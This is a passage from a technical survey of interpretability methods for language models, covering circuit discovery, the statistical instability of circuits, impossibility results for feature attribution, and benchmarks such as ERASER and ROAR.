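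Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November with a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that passes each token through only some of its MLP neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations on every forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which other neurons drive it and how later parts of the network use its output. Most neurons had either a single group or one that accounted for nearly all their effect, though they accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

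They also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron. In one test, another model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because even a vague description such as "something about American geography" would exclude most of it. In a more informative test, they ablated a neuron and substituted activations that a model had predicted from the description. This reversed 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair, but the result applies only where the neuron is strongly active. Researchers outside Goodfire have yet to confirm the company's results.

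Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, cause less trouble when explaining a single prediction than when reusing a neuron's label on other prompts. Tigges and colleagues discuss a neuron that responds mostly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. In a prompt about Denver, the context makes it fairly clear which meaning is relevant.

Nanda's other concern does apply to single predictions. Hindustan Times reports his worry that, even if researchers can understand part of what a neuron does, they will find it hard to guarantee that their account is complete. He imagines a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a harmful plan only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Accurate labels for both neurons would not reveal this. Similarly, labelling each of the 257 neurons for the Dallas prompt would not establish what they compute together.

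## From one prediction to a whole task

Tracing how a model completes one sentence about Dallas doesn't show how it names state capitals in general. To make a general claim, researchers usually repeat a local measurement on many prompts and average the results. Rai, Geva and Yao describe the usual steps in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026):

1. Write a set of prompts for the task, often by filling in a few templates with different names or numbers.
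2. Score every edge on every prompt and average each edge's scores. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another component's input.
3. Keep the highest-scoring edges until they reproduce a chosen share of the model's behaviour, usually at least 80%.

The surviving edges and the components they connect are the circuit. To measure how much of the behaviour it reproduces, researchers replace everything outside the circuit with activations from counterfactual prompts and compute

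$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. Circuit papers call this ratio faithfulness. It is narrower than faithfulness in the general sense because it compares only outputs.

Averaging can hide what happens on individual prompts. Suppose a model uses one mechanism on half the prompts and a different one on the rest:

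| Head | Score on first half | Score on second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Heads A, B and C have the same average effect, so the circuit includes all three and may work well on every prompt. But the model never uses A and B together. Head D has a large effect on every prompt, but the circuit excludes it because its effects cancel in the average.

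### The Mary and John circuit

Wang and colleagues found their circuit in GPT-2 small by hand. They used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input. The circuit's 26 heads fall into seven classes, which the table lists in roughly the order that information passes through them.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
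| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and record the same information |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
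| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues summarise the circuit as a three-step rule: find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left.

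In the first of three tests, the circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which gives the recovered share of 87%. The second test checked that every head was needed. Removing each one changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, though for some heads this showed only after others with a similar role were also removed.

The third test, completeness, checks whether removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model has about the same effect, as it should if the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. This held for random sets of heads and for a whole class. But a search for the sets that would produce the largest mismatch found some that left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model 3.09 apart. So parts of the model outside the circuit can still contribute substantially to the task.

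Wang and colleagues also tried a circuit about half the size, without the negative and backup name movers. Its logit difference differed from the full model's by only 0.1, so it did better on the first test than the 26-head circuit. But it did much worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. A high recovered share therefore isn't a good reason to prefer one circuit over another.

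### The same circuit on different prompts

The three-step rule should fail if both names occur twice, because it would discard both. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by adding a second mention of Mary, such as "Mary was happy", before the sentence in which John gives the drink. They compared the full model with the 26-head circuit on 200 prompts of each type.

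| Prompt type | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The full model still preferred "Mary", though less strongly. Surprisingly, the circuit hardly got worse, and on the third type its logit difference was more than twice the model's.

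Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. In the original prompts only "John" occurs twice, so the circuit includes the connections from the second "John" to the duplicate token heads but none from a second "Mary". During the test, researchers hold everything outside the circuit at its average value. The later heads therefore receive no information that "Mary" also occurs twice, and they suppress only "John". In the full model, head 8.6 attends about equally to the two repeated names, while in the isolated circuit it clearly attends more to "John".

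The test setup gave the circuit the answer, so someone who checked only whether the circuit solved the new prompts would have concluded that it generalised perfectly.

Nainani and colleagues then used the original method to search for circuits for the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads and 110 edges as in the original circuit, plus 10 new edges for each extra "Mary". These circuits recovered a little under 80% of the model's logit difference. The heads therefore generalise well, but the three-step rule doesn't. It isn't fully clear how the model decides which repeated name to suppress. Head 2.2 seems to be part of the answer. It mostly attends to whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is the recipient's.

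When Franco and colleagues traced GPT-2 small one prompt at a time, they found two groups of circuits, which also differed by the order of the names. They extended their comparison to versions of the task in four languages and found that the circuits shared components, but the signals passed between those components often differed.

### Searching for circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues' search took a lot of manual work. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated much of it with ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). The program works backwards from the output, testing one edge at a time. It replaces the activation passing along the edge with its value from a counterfactual prompt. If the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, the program removes the edge permanently. The remaining edges form the circuit.

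ACDC treats redundancy differently from a search that tests each edge separately, because the edges it removes stay removed. If either of two edges is enough for the prediction, ACDC removes the first one it tests, since the second is still enough. It then keeps the second, which is now necessary. The resulting circuit works but contains only one of the two routes, and the order of testing determines which.

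The search is also slow. GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges, and Llama 3.1 8B has about a million. Measuring an edge's effect exactly takes two runs of the model per prompt, so scoring 10,000 edges on 1,000 prompts takes 20 million runs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with the gradient estimate used in attribution patching. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

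$$\hat{s}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial i_v}$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and counterfactual prompts, $i_v$ is the input to $v$, and $L$ is the output measure. The score estimates how $L$ would change if only $v$ received the counterfactual output of $u$. The cost per prompt is the same as for attribution patching, however many edges there are.

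EAP inherits the weakness of plain gradients, which can be close to zero where the output is flat. EAP-IG, which combines it with integrated gradients, therefore averages the gradient over $K$ points on a straight line between the embeddings of the two prompts:

$$\hat{s}_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial L(x^k)}{\partial i_v}$$

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) point out in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this average gives every point the same weight, even though an activation may change a lot between some points and hardly at all between others. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the line and rises to 1 in the second half, while the gradient is 4 in the first half and 0 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 2 and gives a score of 2. But the activation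 changed only where the output didn't respond to it, so a score of 0 makes more sense.

Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation over that stretch of the line, which gives 0 here. When they repeated each search on different samples of prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

These methods normally give each edge one score for the whole prompt. However, the duplicate token heads matter at the second "John" and may do nothing useful at "store". An edge that scored +1 at one position and −1 at another would also appear unimportant if the program added the two scores. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each head at each position as a separate unit.

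Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, extended EAP in the same way. Because the tenth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another, they label spans of text that have the same role across prompts, such as "first name" or "repeated name", and average the scores within each label. They report that the resulting circuits have a better trade-off between size and recovered behaviour than circuits that ignore position.

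### One circuit, several mechanisms

Rai and colleagues created the situation in the earlier table by mixing two unrelated tasks. The first was addition, such as "10 + 50 =", and the second was entity binding, which asks what is in a box after a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C". They ran EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B with addition prompts alone, entity-binding prompts alone, and an equal mixture of the two, and kept 5% of the edges each time.

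| Prompts used to find the circuit | Recovered share on addition | Recovered share on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are almost useless on each other's task, so the model evidently handles the tasks differently. Yet the mixture produced a single circuit that works on both. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit. The recovered share gave no sign that the circuit was a combination.

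Rai and colleagues tested whether one task can contain several mechanisms. They wrote variants of four tasks, differing in wording, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant. They compared 136 pairs of variants in three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list recovered 93% of the behaviour on its own prompts but only 27% when the question was about the eighth object.

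The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret than the 7 failures, because any shortfall larger than the sampling noise counted as a failure, even if the circuit still recovered most of the behaviour. Edge overlap doesn't distinguish the one-way pairs well, since their median overlap was 0.55, compared with 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their individual edge scores before averaging, so that each group gets its own circuit. The grouping separated the variants in all seven of the clearest cases. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

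Wu and colleagues found a sharper division by searching for a separate circuit on each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, such as "The book on the table", written in several templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but sharing almost no edges across groups. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase any task in an unlimited number of ways. The evidence doesn't establish this, since an unlimited number of templates could still use a small number of mechanisms. But it does mean that a circuit found on a few templates might not work on others.

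### How much a circuit depends on the sample

Even with a fixed task and templates, a different sample of prompts can produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds considerable noise to the variation already in the model.

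They then ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled datasets, each made by drawing prompts at random from the original set with replacement. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56, which is about the score of two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges.

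Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise in each edge's score, but the cut-off for keeping edges magnifies the noise that remains. When two edges with nearly equal averages fall on either side of the cut-off, a different sample can reverse which one is kept. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their index counts all edges equally, so the important edges could stay the same while minor ones change.

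When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the average overlap was higher, at 0.80. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that some templates share almost no edges. The likely explanation is that Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. An average over a similar mixture of prompts can be stable even if the prompts in it use different edges. (The paraphrasing test also left out subject-verb agreement, the task with the clearest split in Wu and colleagues' results.)

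The search settings also matter. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In one task, the model had to complete a date range with a later year. Two versions of EAP-IG that combined scores differently and used different replacement activations found circuits of 10 and 28 edges, sharing only 3. Each circuit disagreed with the full model's answer on about 20% of prompts, so accuracy was no basis for choosing between them.

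The results for the Mary and John task are less informative because none of the circuits works. They had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so it is unsurprising that they also overlapped very little.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers resample their prompts at least 100 times and report the average overlap. They tentatively suggest treating a circuit as stable if the average is above 0.8. Most of the circuits in their resampling test would probably fall short of that threshold.

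### Comparing a circuit with random components

A circuit's effect on the output is not very informative if other components would have the same effect. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) used random controls to test whether a small group of components makes code models prefer Python to Rust, C# and PHP. They ran 55 experiments on ten models.

Their main prompts showed a short function and ended with a language tag, so the model had to begin a function in that language. They measured the total probability of tokens that typically begin code in the other language, minus the total for tokens that typically begin Python code. This measure differed between the two kinds of prompt by an average of about 1.6 out of a possible 2.

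To find a circuit, they ablated each head and MLP block separately and kept the 12 with the largest effects. They then patched activations from the other language's prompt into the Python prompt, adding components one by one until the effect reached 90% of that from patching all 12. They compared the circuit's effect with that of 30 random sets of the same size, using Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, without assuming that the two groups have equal spreads.

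Running the test in many settings raises the chance of a false positive. With 15 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one is 54% even if no circuit is special. Kumar and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the 15 p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the first with 0.05 × 1/15, the second with 0.05 × 2/15 and so on, finds the last p-value below its limit, and accepts the results for that p-value and all smaller ones. This is meant to keep the expected share of false positives among the accepted results below 5%.

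| Models and prompts | Components kept after ablation | Circuits that beat random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, tagged prompts | 12 | 1 of 15 |
| Base models, tagged prompts | 40 | 6 of 15 |
| Instruction-tuned models, tagged prompts | 12 | 2 of 15 |
| Base models, natural code | 12 | 0 of 10 |

Someone who kept 12 components would conclude that the preference is almost never localised, while someone who kept 40 would find a circuit in 40% of settings. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for several numbers of components, since researchers usually choose the number by convention.

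Four of the six successes moved the measure by less than 0.07, so they beat the random sets but changed the preference only slightly. Of the two large effects, one came from a circuit of 39 of the 40 possible components, too many to be a compact mechanism. The other used only four components and reversed the preference, making Qwen2.5-Coder-7B favour PHP after a Python tag.

The random sets may also be too weak a baseline. They matched the circuits in size, but the paper doesn't mention matching them by component type, and the circuits consisted mainly of MLP blocks. These models have far more heads than MLP blocks, so a random set would contain mostly heads, each of which usually adds less to the output than an MLP block. The 64 pairs of tagged prompts also came from only four function templates, so they are less independent than the test assumes.

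On natural code, the measured difference between languages fell from about 1.6 to about 0.01. The natural examples ended at arbitrary points, where the next token was unlikely to be a keyword of either language, so the drop doesn't mean that the preference had disappeared. The tagged prompts have the opposite problem, because they force the model to choose a language. With plain instructions and no tag, the models leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 settings, but usually only slightly.

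### What a general claim needs

Suppose patching shows that head 9.9 helps GPT-2 small choose "Mary" on one prompt. Before claiming that the model uses this head to identify recipients in general, a researcher should check that the effect appears on most individual prompts, including some from templates not used in the search. The effect should also be larger than that of random heads from similar layers and should persist when the sample or settings change.

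Removing the head should harm this task more than others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, most of the circuits built from whole heads and MLP blocks failed this test. To support a claim about how the head works, researchers also have to check that it responds to the same information on new prompts in the full model, because an isolated circuit can get the right answer for a reason that doesn't apply to the full model.

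A sound explanation of a whole task can still fail to explain a particular prediction. If a head scores 2 on 5 prompts out of 100 and 0 on the rest, its average score is only 0.1, so it will probably be left out of the circuit. The circuit could then recover most of the average behaviour while lacking a head that matters on those five prompts.

Another difficult case is the roughly 0.7% of original sentences in which GPT-2 small wrongly gives the repeated name a higher logit than the recipient. Wang and colleagues' circuit describes how the model usually gets the answer right, so it doesn't explain these errors, and researchers would have to trace them separately.

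It is also hard to tell how well a circuit accounts for a single prompt. Wu and colleagues scored this by dividing the circuit's error by the size of the model's own response to the change of prompt. If the circuit is off by 0.1 and the model's response is 1.0, the score is 0.1, which is fairly good. If the model's response is only 0.005, the same error gives a score of 20. They found scores this high on single prompts and showed that a small denominator was usually the cause. A very bad score on one prompt may therefore mean only that the model barely distinguished the two answers.

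Wu and Barez developed a different score for single prompts and searched for a separate circuit for each query. They report that small circuits recovered much of the model's performance on individual queries, including Mary and John sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice exam questions.

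## Mathematical limits of attribution

Some of the errors described so far come from approximations or small samples, and more computation would reduce them. Other problems remain even when every score is exact.

### Same score, opposite behaviour

Researchers often choose an attribution method because it satisfies certain axioms. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied two of them. Completeness, already familiar from integrated gradients, requires the scores to add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average output, if the baseline is a set of inputs). Linearity, as they define it, concerns models whose output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input:

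$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \cdots + f_p(x_p)$$

In such a model, each input must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy both axioms.

Two functions of a single input show the problem. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1.

| | $f(x) = x$ | $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, 0 | 0 | 0 |
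| Output at the input, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated-gradients score | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at the input | 1 | −1 |
| Output at 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

With only one input, completeness alone forces the score to be 1 for both functions. Someone who sees only that score can't tell whether raising the input slightly would raise or lower the output.

Functions that are identical near the input can also get different scores. Suppose a third function falls in a straight line from 5 to 0.5 as its input goes from 0 to 0.5, then equals $x$ from there upwards. Near 1 it equals $f$, but its score is 1 − 5 = −4. Nor does a score of zero show that a function is flat at the input, since $x - x^2$ scores zero but has a slope of −1 there.

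When a model has several inputs, completeness determines only the sum of their scores. But if the model depends on just one input, linearity gives that input the same score as in the single-input case, so the same constructions work.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result. For any behaviour near the input and any score, a rich enough class of models contains one with both. Suppose a user applies some rule to the score to decide whether the output rises or falls with an input. Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right for any rising model, and sensitivity its lowest chance for any falling model. Then

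$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

No rule based on the score can guarantee a higher sum than a coin flip, which achieves 0.5 + 0.5, or always answering "rising", which achieves 1 + 0.

The proof assumes that the class includes models that combine the behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size can meet. It also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

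### Which questions the theorem covers

The theorem concerns how the output would change if one input moved a limited distance from its current value. This includes whether the output is sensitive to that input at all, and whether raising or lowering it would improve the result. As an example of the risk, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

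The theorem does not affect linear models, for which most methods give the right answer. It also does not cover plain gradients, which are neither complete nor dependent on a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can reliably detect sensitivity to small enough changes, although they can fail for larger ones. If the question is only how far the output has moved from its baseline value, a complete method's scores add up to the answer.

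We can infer little about typical models from a worst-case guarantee, so it matters how often the problem arises. One example is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline inputs average 0 and their squares average 0.6, any complete method gives a score of $0.4a - 1$, while the slope is $2a - 1$. The two have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. These functions are far too simple for the main theorem to apply.

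Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they checked whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted it about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

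They did not test language models, where integrated gradients have had some success. In Liu and colleagues' ablation tests, the method found influential tokens much better than chance. The two results are compatible because those tests replaced embeddings with zeros, which moves a token all the way to the baseline. Integrated gradients divide up exactly the change in output between the prompt and the baseline.

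The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues assumes inputs that vary continuously. They say it extends to inputs with more than a few possible values, but a word in a deletion experiment is only present or absent, so the proof doesn't directly cover Shapley values for words. A similar ambiguity still arises, because Shapley values alone can't show whether either of two words is enough for the prediction or the model needs both.

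### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs until the answer is clear. This is guaranteed to work if we know a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes.

Suppose the slope of a model's output never exceeds 1, and a user wants to know whether the output changes by 0.01 anywhere within an input range of 0.05. If it does, the limit on the slope means the output must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of the range. Each random query then has at least a 20% chance of detecting the change, and 11 queries together have at least a 91% chance. The test never gives a false alarm for a model that ignores the input. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate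 that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 queries.

Some questions about a prompt can be answered with a few model runs. Two runs are enough to find out whether GPT-2 small would still prefer "Mary" if the second "John" were "Mary". Finding out whether any natural rewording would reverse the preference is much harder, because nobody can try them all. An attribution method can suggest which words to change first, and running the model on the changed prompts then shows whether the preference reverses.

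### Rankings across retrained models

A separate result concerns the order in which a method ranks the inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, consider a family of models trained for the same purpose and three properties of a ranking:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one input a higher score than another, the ranking puts that input first.
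- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model in the family.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one input ahead of the other in every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

No ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete if the family of models has a property called the Rashomon property, which means that for any two inputs in a strongly correlated group, one model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. This follows because a complete ranking has to put one of the two inputs first, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for every model. The order is then unfaithful to any model that scores the other input higher.

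Correlation makes such disagreements likely because two inputs that carry nearly the same information can substitute for each other, and random choices during training may determine which one a model relies on. In 50 models trained on breast cancer data, the order of importance of two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 flipped 48% of the time between random seeds. But the inputs also have to be about equally useful. In data from the lender Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, even though one had a correlation of 0.86, because one input in each pair was clearly more important.

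This result is easy to confuse with the theorem about completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe that theorem as proving that no method can satisfy both axioms, because integrated gradients satisfies both.

The ranking result is not a problem for a single fixed language model, because sorting that model's scores gives a faithful and complete order (barring exact ties). It becomes a problem when someone expects the same order from a retrained model, or wants to say which words such models rely on in general. The main analysis uses scores averaged over a dataset, but the same proof works for scores on one prompt if two models differ on that prompt.

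The evidence from language models is limited. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT five times to classify sentiment and ranked the tokens in ten sentences by how much attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of adjacent pairs, including the pair "not" and "bad", where unstable means a flip rate above 10%. With five models, a different order in one model was enough to exceed that threshold. Attention is also a doubtful measure of influence, and Caraker and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

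Their remedy is to average the scores from many models and report ties between inputs that can't be separated. This gives a more stable account of the family of models, but it doesn't explain why the particular model someone is using gave its answer.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Looking inside a network may not settle which explanation is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched small networks to check whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one passes the usual tests.

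Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute even this simple function. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

They searched in two directions. In the first, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own, kept those that always gave the right answer, and listed the logic gates consistent with each neuron's activations. In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value to its value on another input, patched the matching neurons the same way, and compared the outputs.

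| What they searched for | Number that passed perfectly |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR on their own | 85 |
| Interpretations of each circuit | 535.8 on average |
| Placements of the two candidate algorithms | 159 |

The circuits had 45,543 interpretations in total, and both candidate algorithms had perfect placements. The tests therefore determined neither the algorithm nor its location.

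Larger networks made the ambiguity worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

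These counts exaggerate the practical problem somewhat, because two subnetworks that differ by one harmless connection count as two circuits. The networks are also far simpler than language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at larger scale, but argue that anyone who expects it to should explain why. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, different search settings led to different but similarly accurate circuits, so the problem does not seem confined to toy networks.

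*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two causes of this ambiguity. Underspecification means that the available data fit several explanations, and mainly affects methods that don't intervene on the model, such as probes. Overdetermination means that the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. The paper's title refers to a related problem, which is that some methods find plausible explanations even in random networks.

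### Does there have to be one explanation?

One response is that science often tolerates several explanations. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. In a redundant network, two circuits may both be real, and an accurate explanation should include both. But if a neuron is an OR gate under one interpretation and an AND gate under another, the two interpretations conflict, and this response doesn't resolve the conflict.

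A more pragmatic response is that an explanation only has to predict what the model will do or help someone control it. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used this argument to defend subspace patching against the criticism that its results are illusory. The argument is reasonable for a limited purpose, such as finding a change that corrects one answer. But two explanations that have made the same predictions on every test so far may predict different results for the next intervention, so an explanation's success at one task doesn't justify relying on it for another.

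Stricter criteria can rule out some candidate explanations. For example, ablating a head that is sufficient on its own shows whether it is also necessary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends using more varied interventions to address overdetermination. It also recommends addressing underspecification by restricting the kinds of explanation allowed, for instance by preferring simple ones.

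Stricter testing and a preference for simplicity may still leave more than one explanation. The 159 placements in the XOR network had all passed a demanding patching test. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help when two heads are interchangeable, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring sparse circuits also left more than one candidate. They suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

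The ambiguity can be even greater for a single prediction. Any circuit that is correct on all four XOR inputs is also correct on each one, and other circuits may be correct on one input but wrong on the rest. Reproducing one answer is therefore a weak test of a circuit, and a researcher needs further interventions or related prompts to narrow the possibilities.

When several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of whichever one the search happened to find. A list of 45,543 interpretations would be too long to be useful, but a researcher could still report which components appear in every remaining circuit and which appear in only some.

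## Testing the methods themselves

Explanation methods are hard to test because the true explanation is usually unknown. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew what mattered to a model would not need a method to estimate it. Researchers therefore test a method indirectly by deleting the words it selects, comparing its choices with people's, running it on a network that has learned nothing, or building a network whose workings they know in advance.

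### Deleting the chosen words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, define two deletion scores. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction on a text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that an explanation selects:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to a film review being positive. The probability falls to 0.30 without the words an explanation picked out, and to 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.60, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

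An explanation can score well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness. If a review contains "superb" and "wonderful" and either word alone is enough for the verdict, an explanation that selects only "superb" has a perfect sufficiency of 0. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, which is a poor score, because "wonderful" still supports the verdict after "superb" is removed.

An explanation that selects the whole text would do well on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so comparisons have to hold the number of words fixed. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. They compared attention weights, gradients and LIME, and LIME did best on both scores on six of the seven datasets.

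LIME has an advantage in tests that measure the effects of removing words, because it learns its weights from those effects. The test is completely circular for leave-one-out deletion if it removes one word and uses the same output measure. No method can then beat leave-one-out, which by definition selects the word whose removal has the largest effect.

This is fine if someone wants to know what happens when a word is missing, since that is what the test measures. But the score doesn't show that a deletion method is more faithful in general than a gradient method, because the gradient method measures something else.

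### Retraining the model

A deletion score can also be high because the damaged input differs from the model's training data. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect with ResNet-50, an image classifier that is right 76.68% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the pictures' unfamiliar appearance rather than from lost information.

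Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. The method under test scores every pixel in every training and test picture.
2. A program replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, at levels from 10% to 90%.
3. Researchers train five new networks from scratch at each level and measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures.
4. They repeat the procedure with random pixels and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the model at all.

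Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that compute heat maps from many noisy copies of a picture, then combine them by squaring or by taking their variance, did much better.

Hooker and colleagues also showed that ROAR can detect a bad ranking. They made artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of them informative, and ranked the useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as they removed inputs in that order, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the inputs, leaving only the informative ones.

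However, retraining produces a new network, which may not rely on the same inputs as the original. Suppose a model uses only the first of two mentions of a date. A faithful explanation highlights that mention, but once it is removed, a retrained model can learn to use the second. Accuracy then stays the same, so the explanation gets no credit. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy at the level of removal where the last redundant copy disappears.

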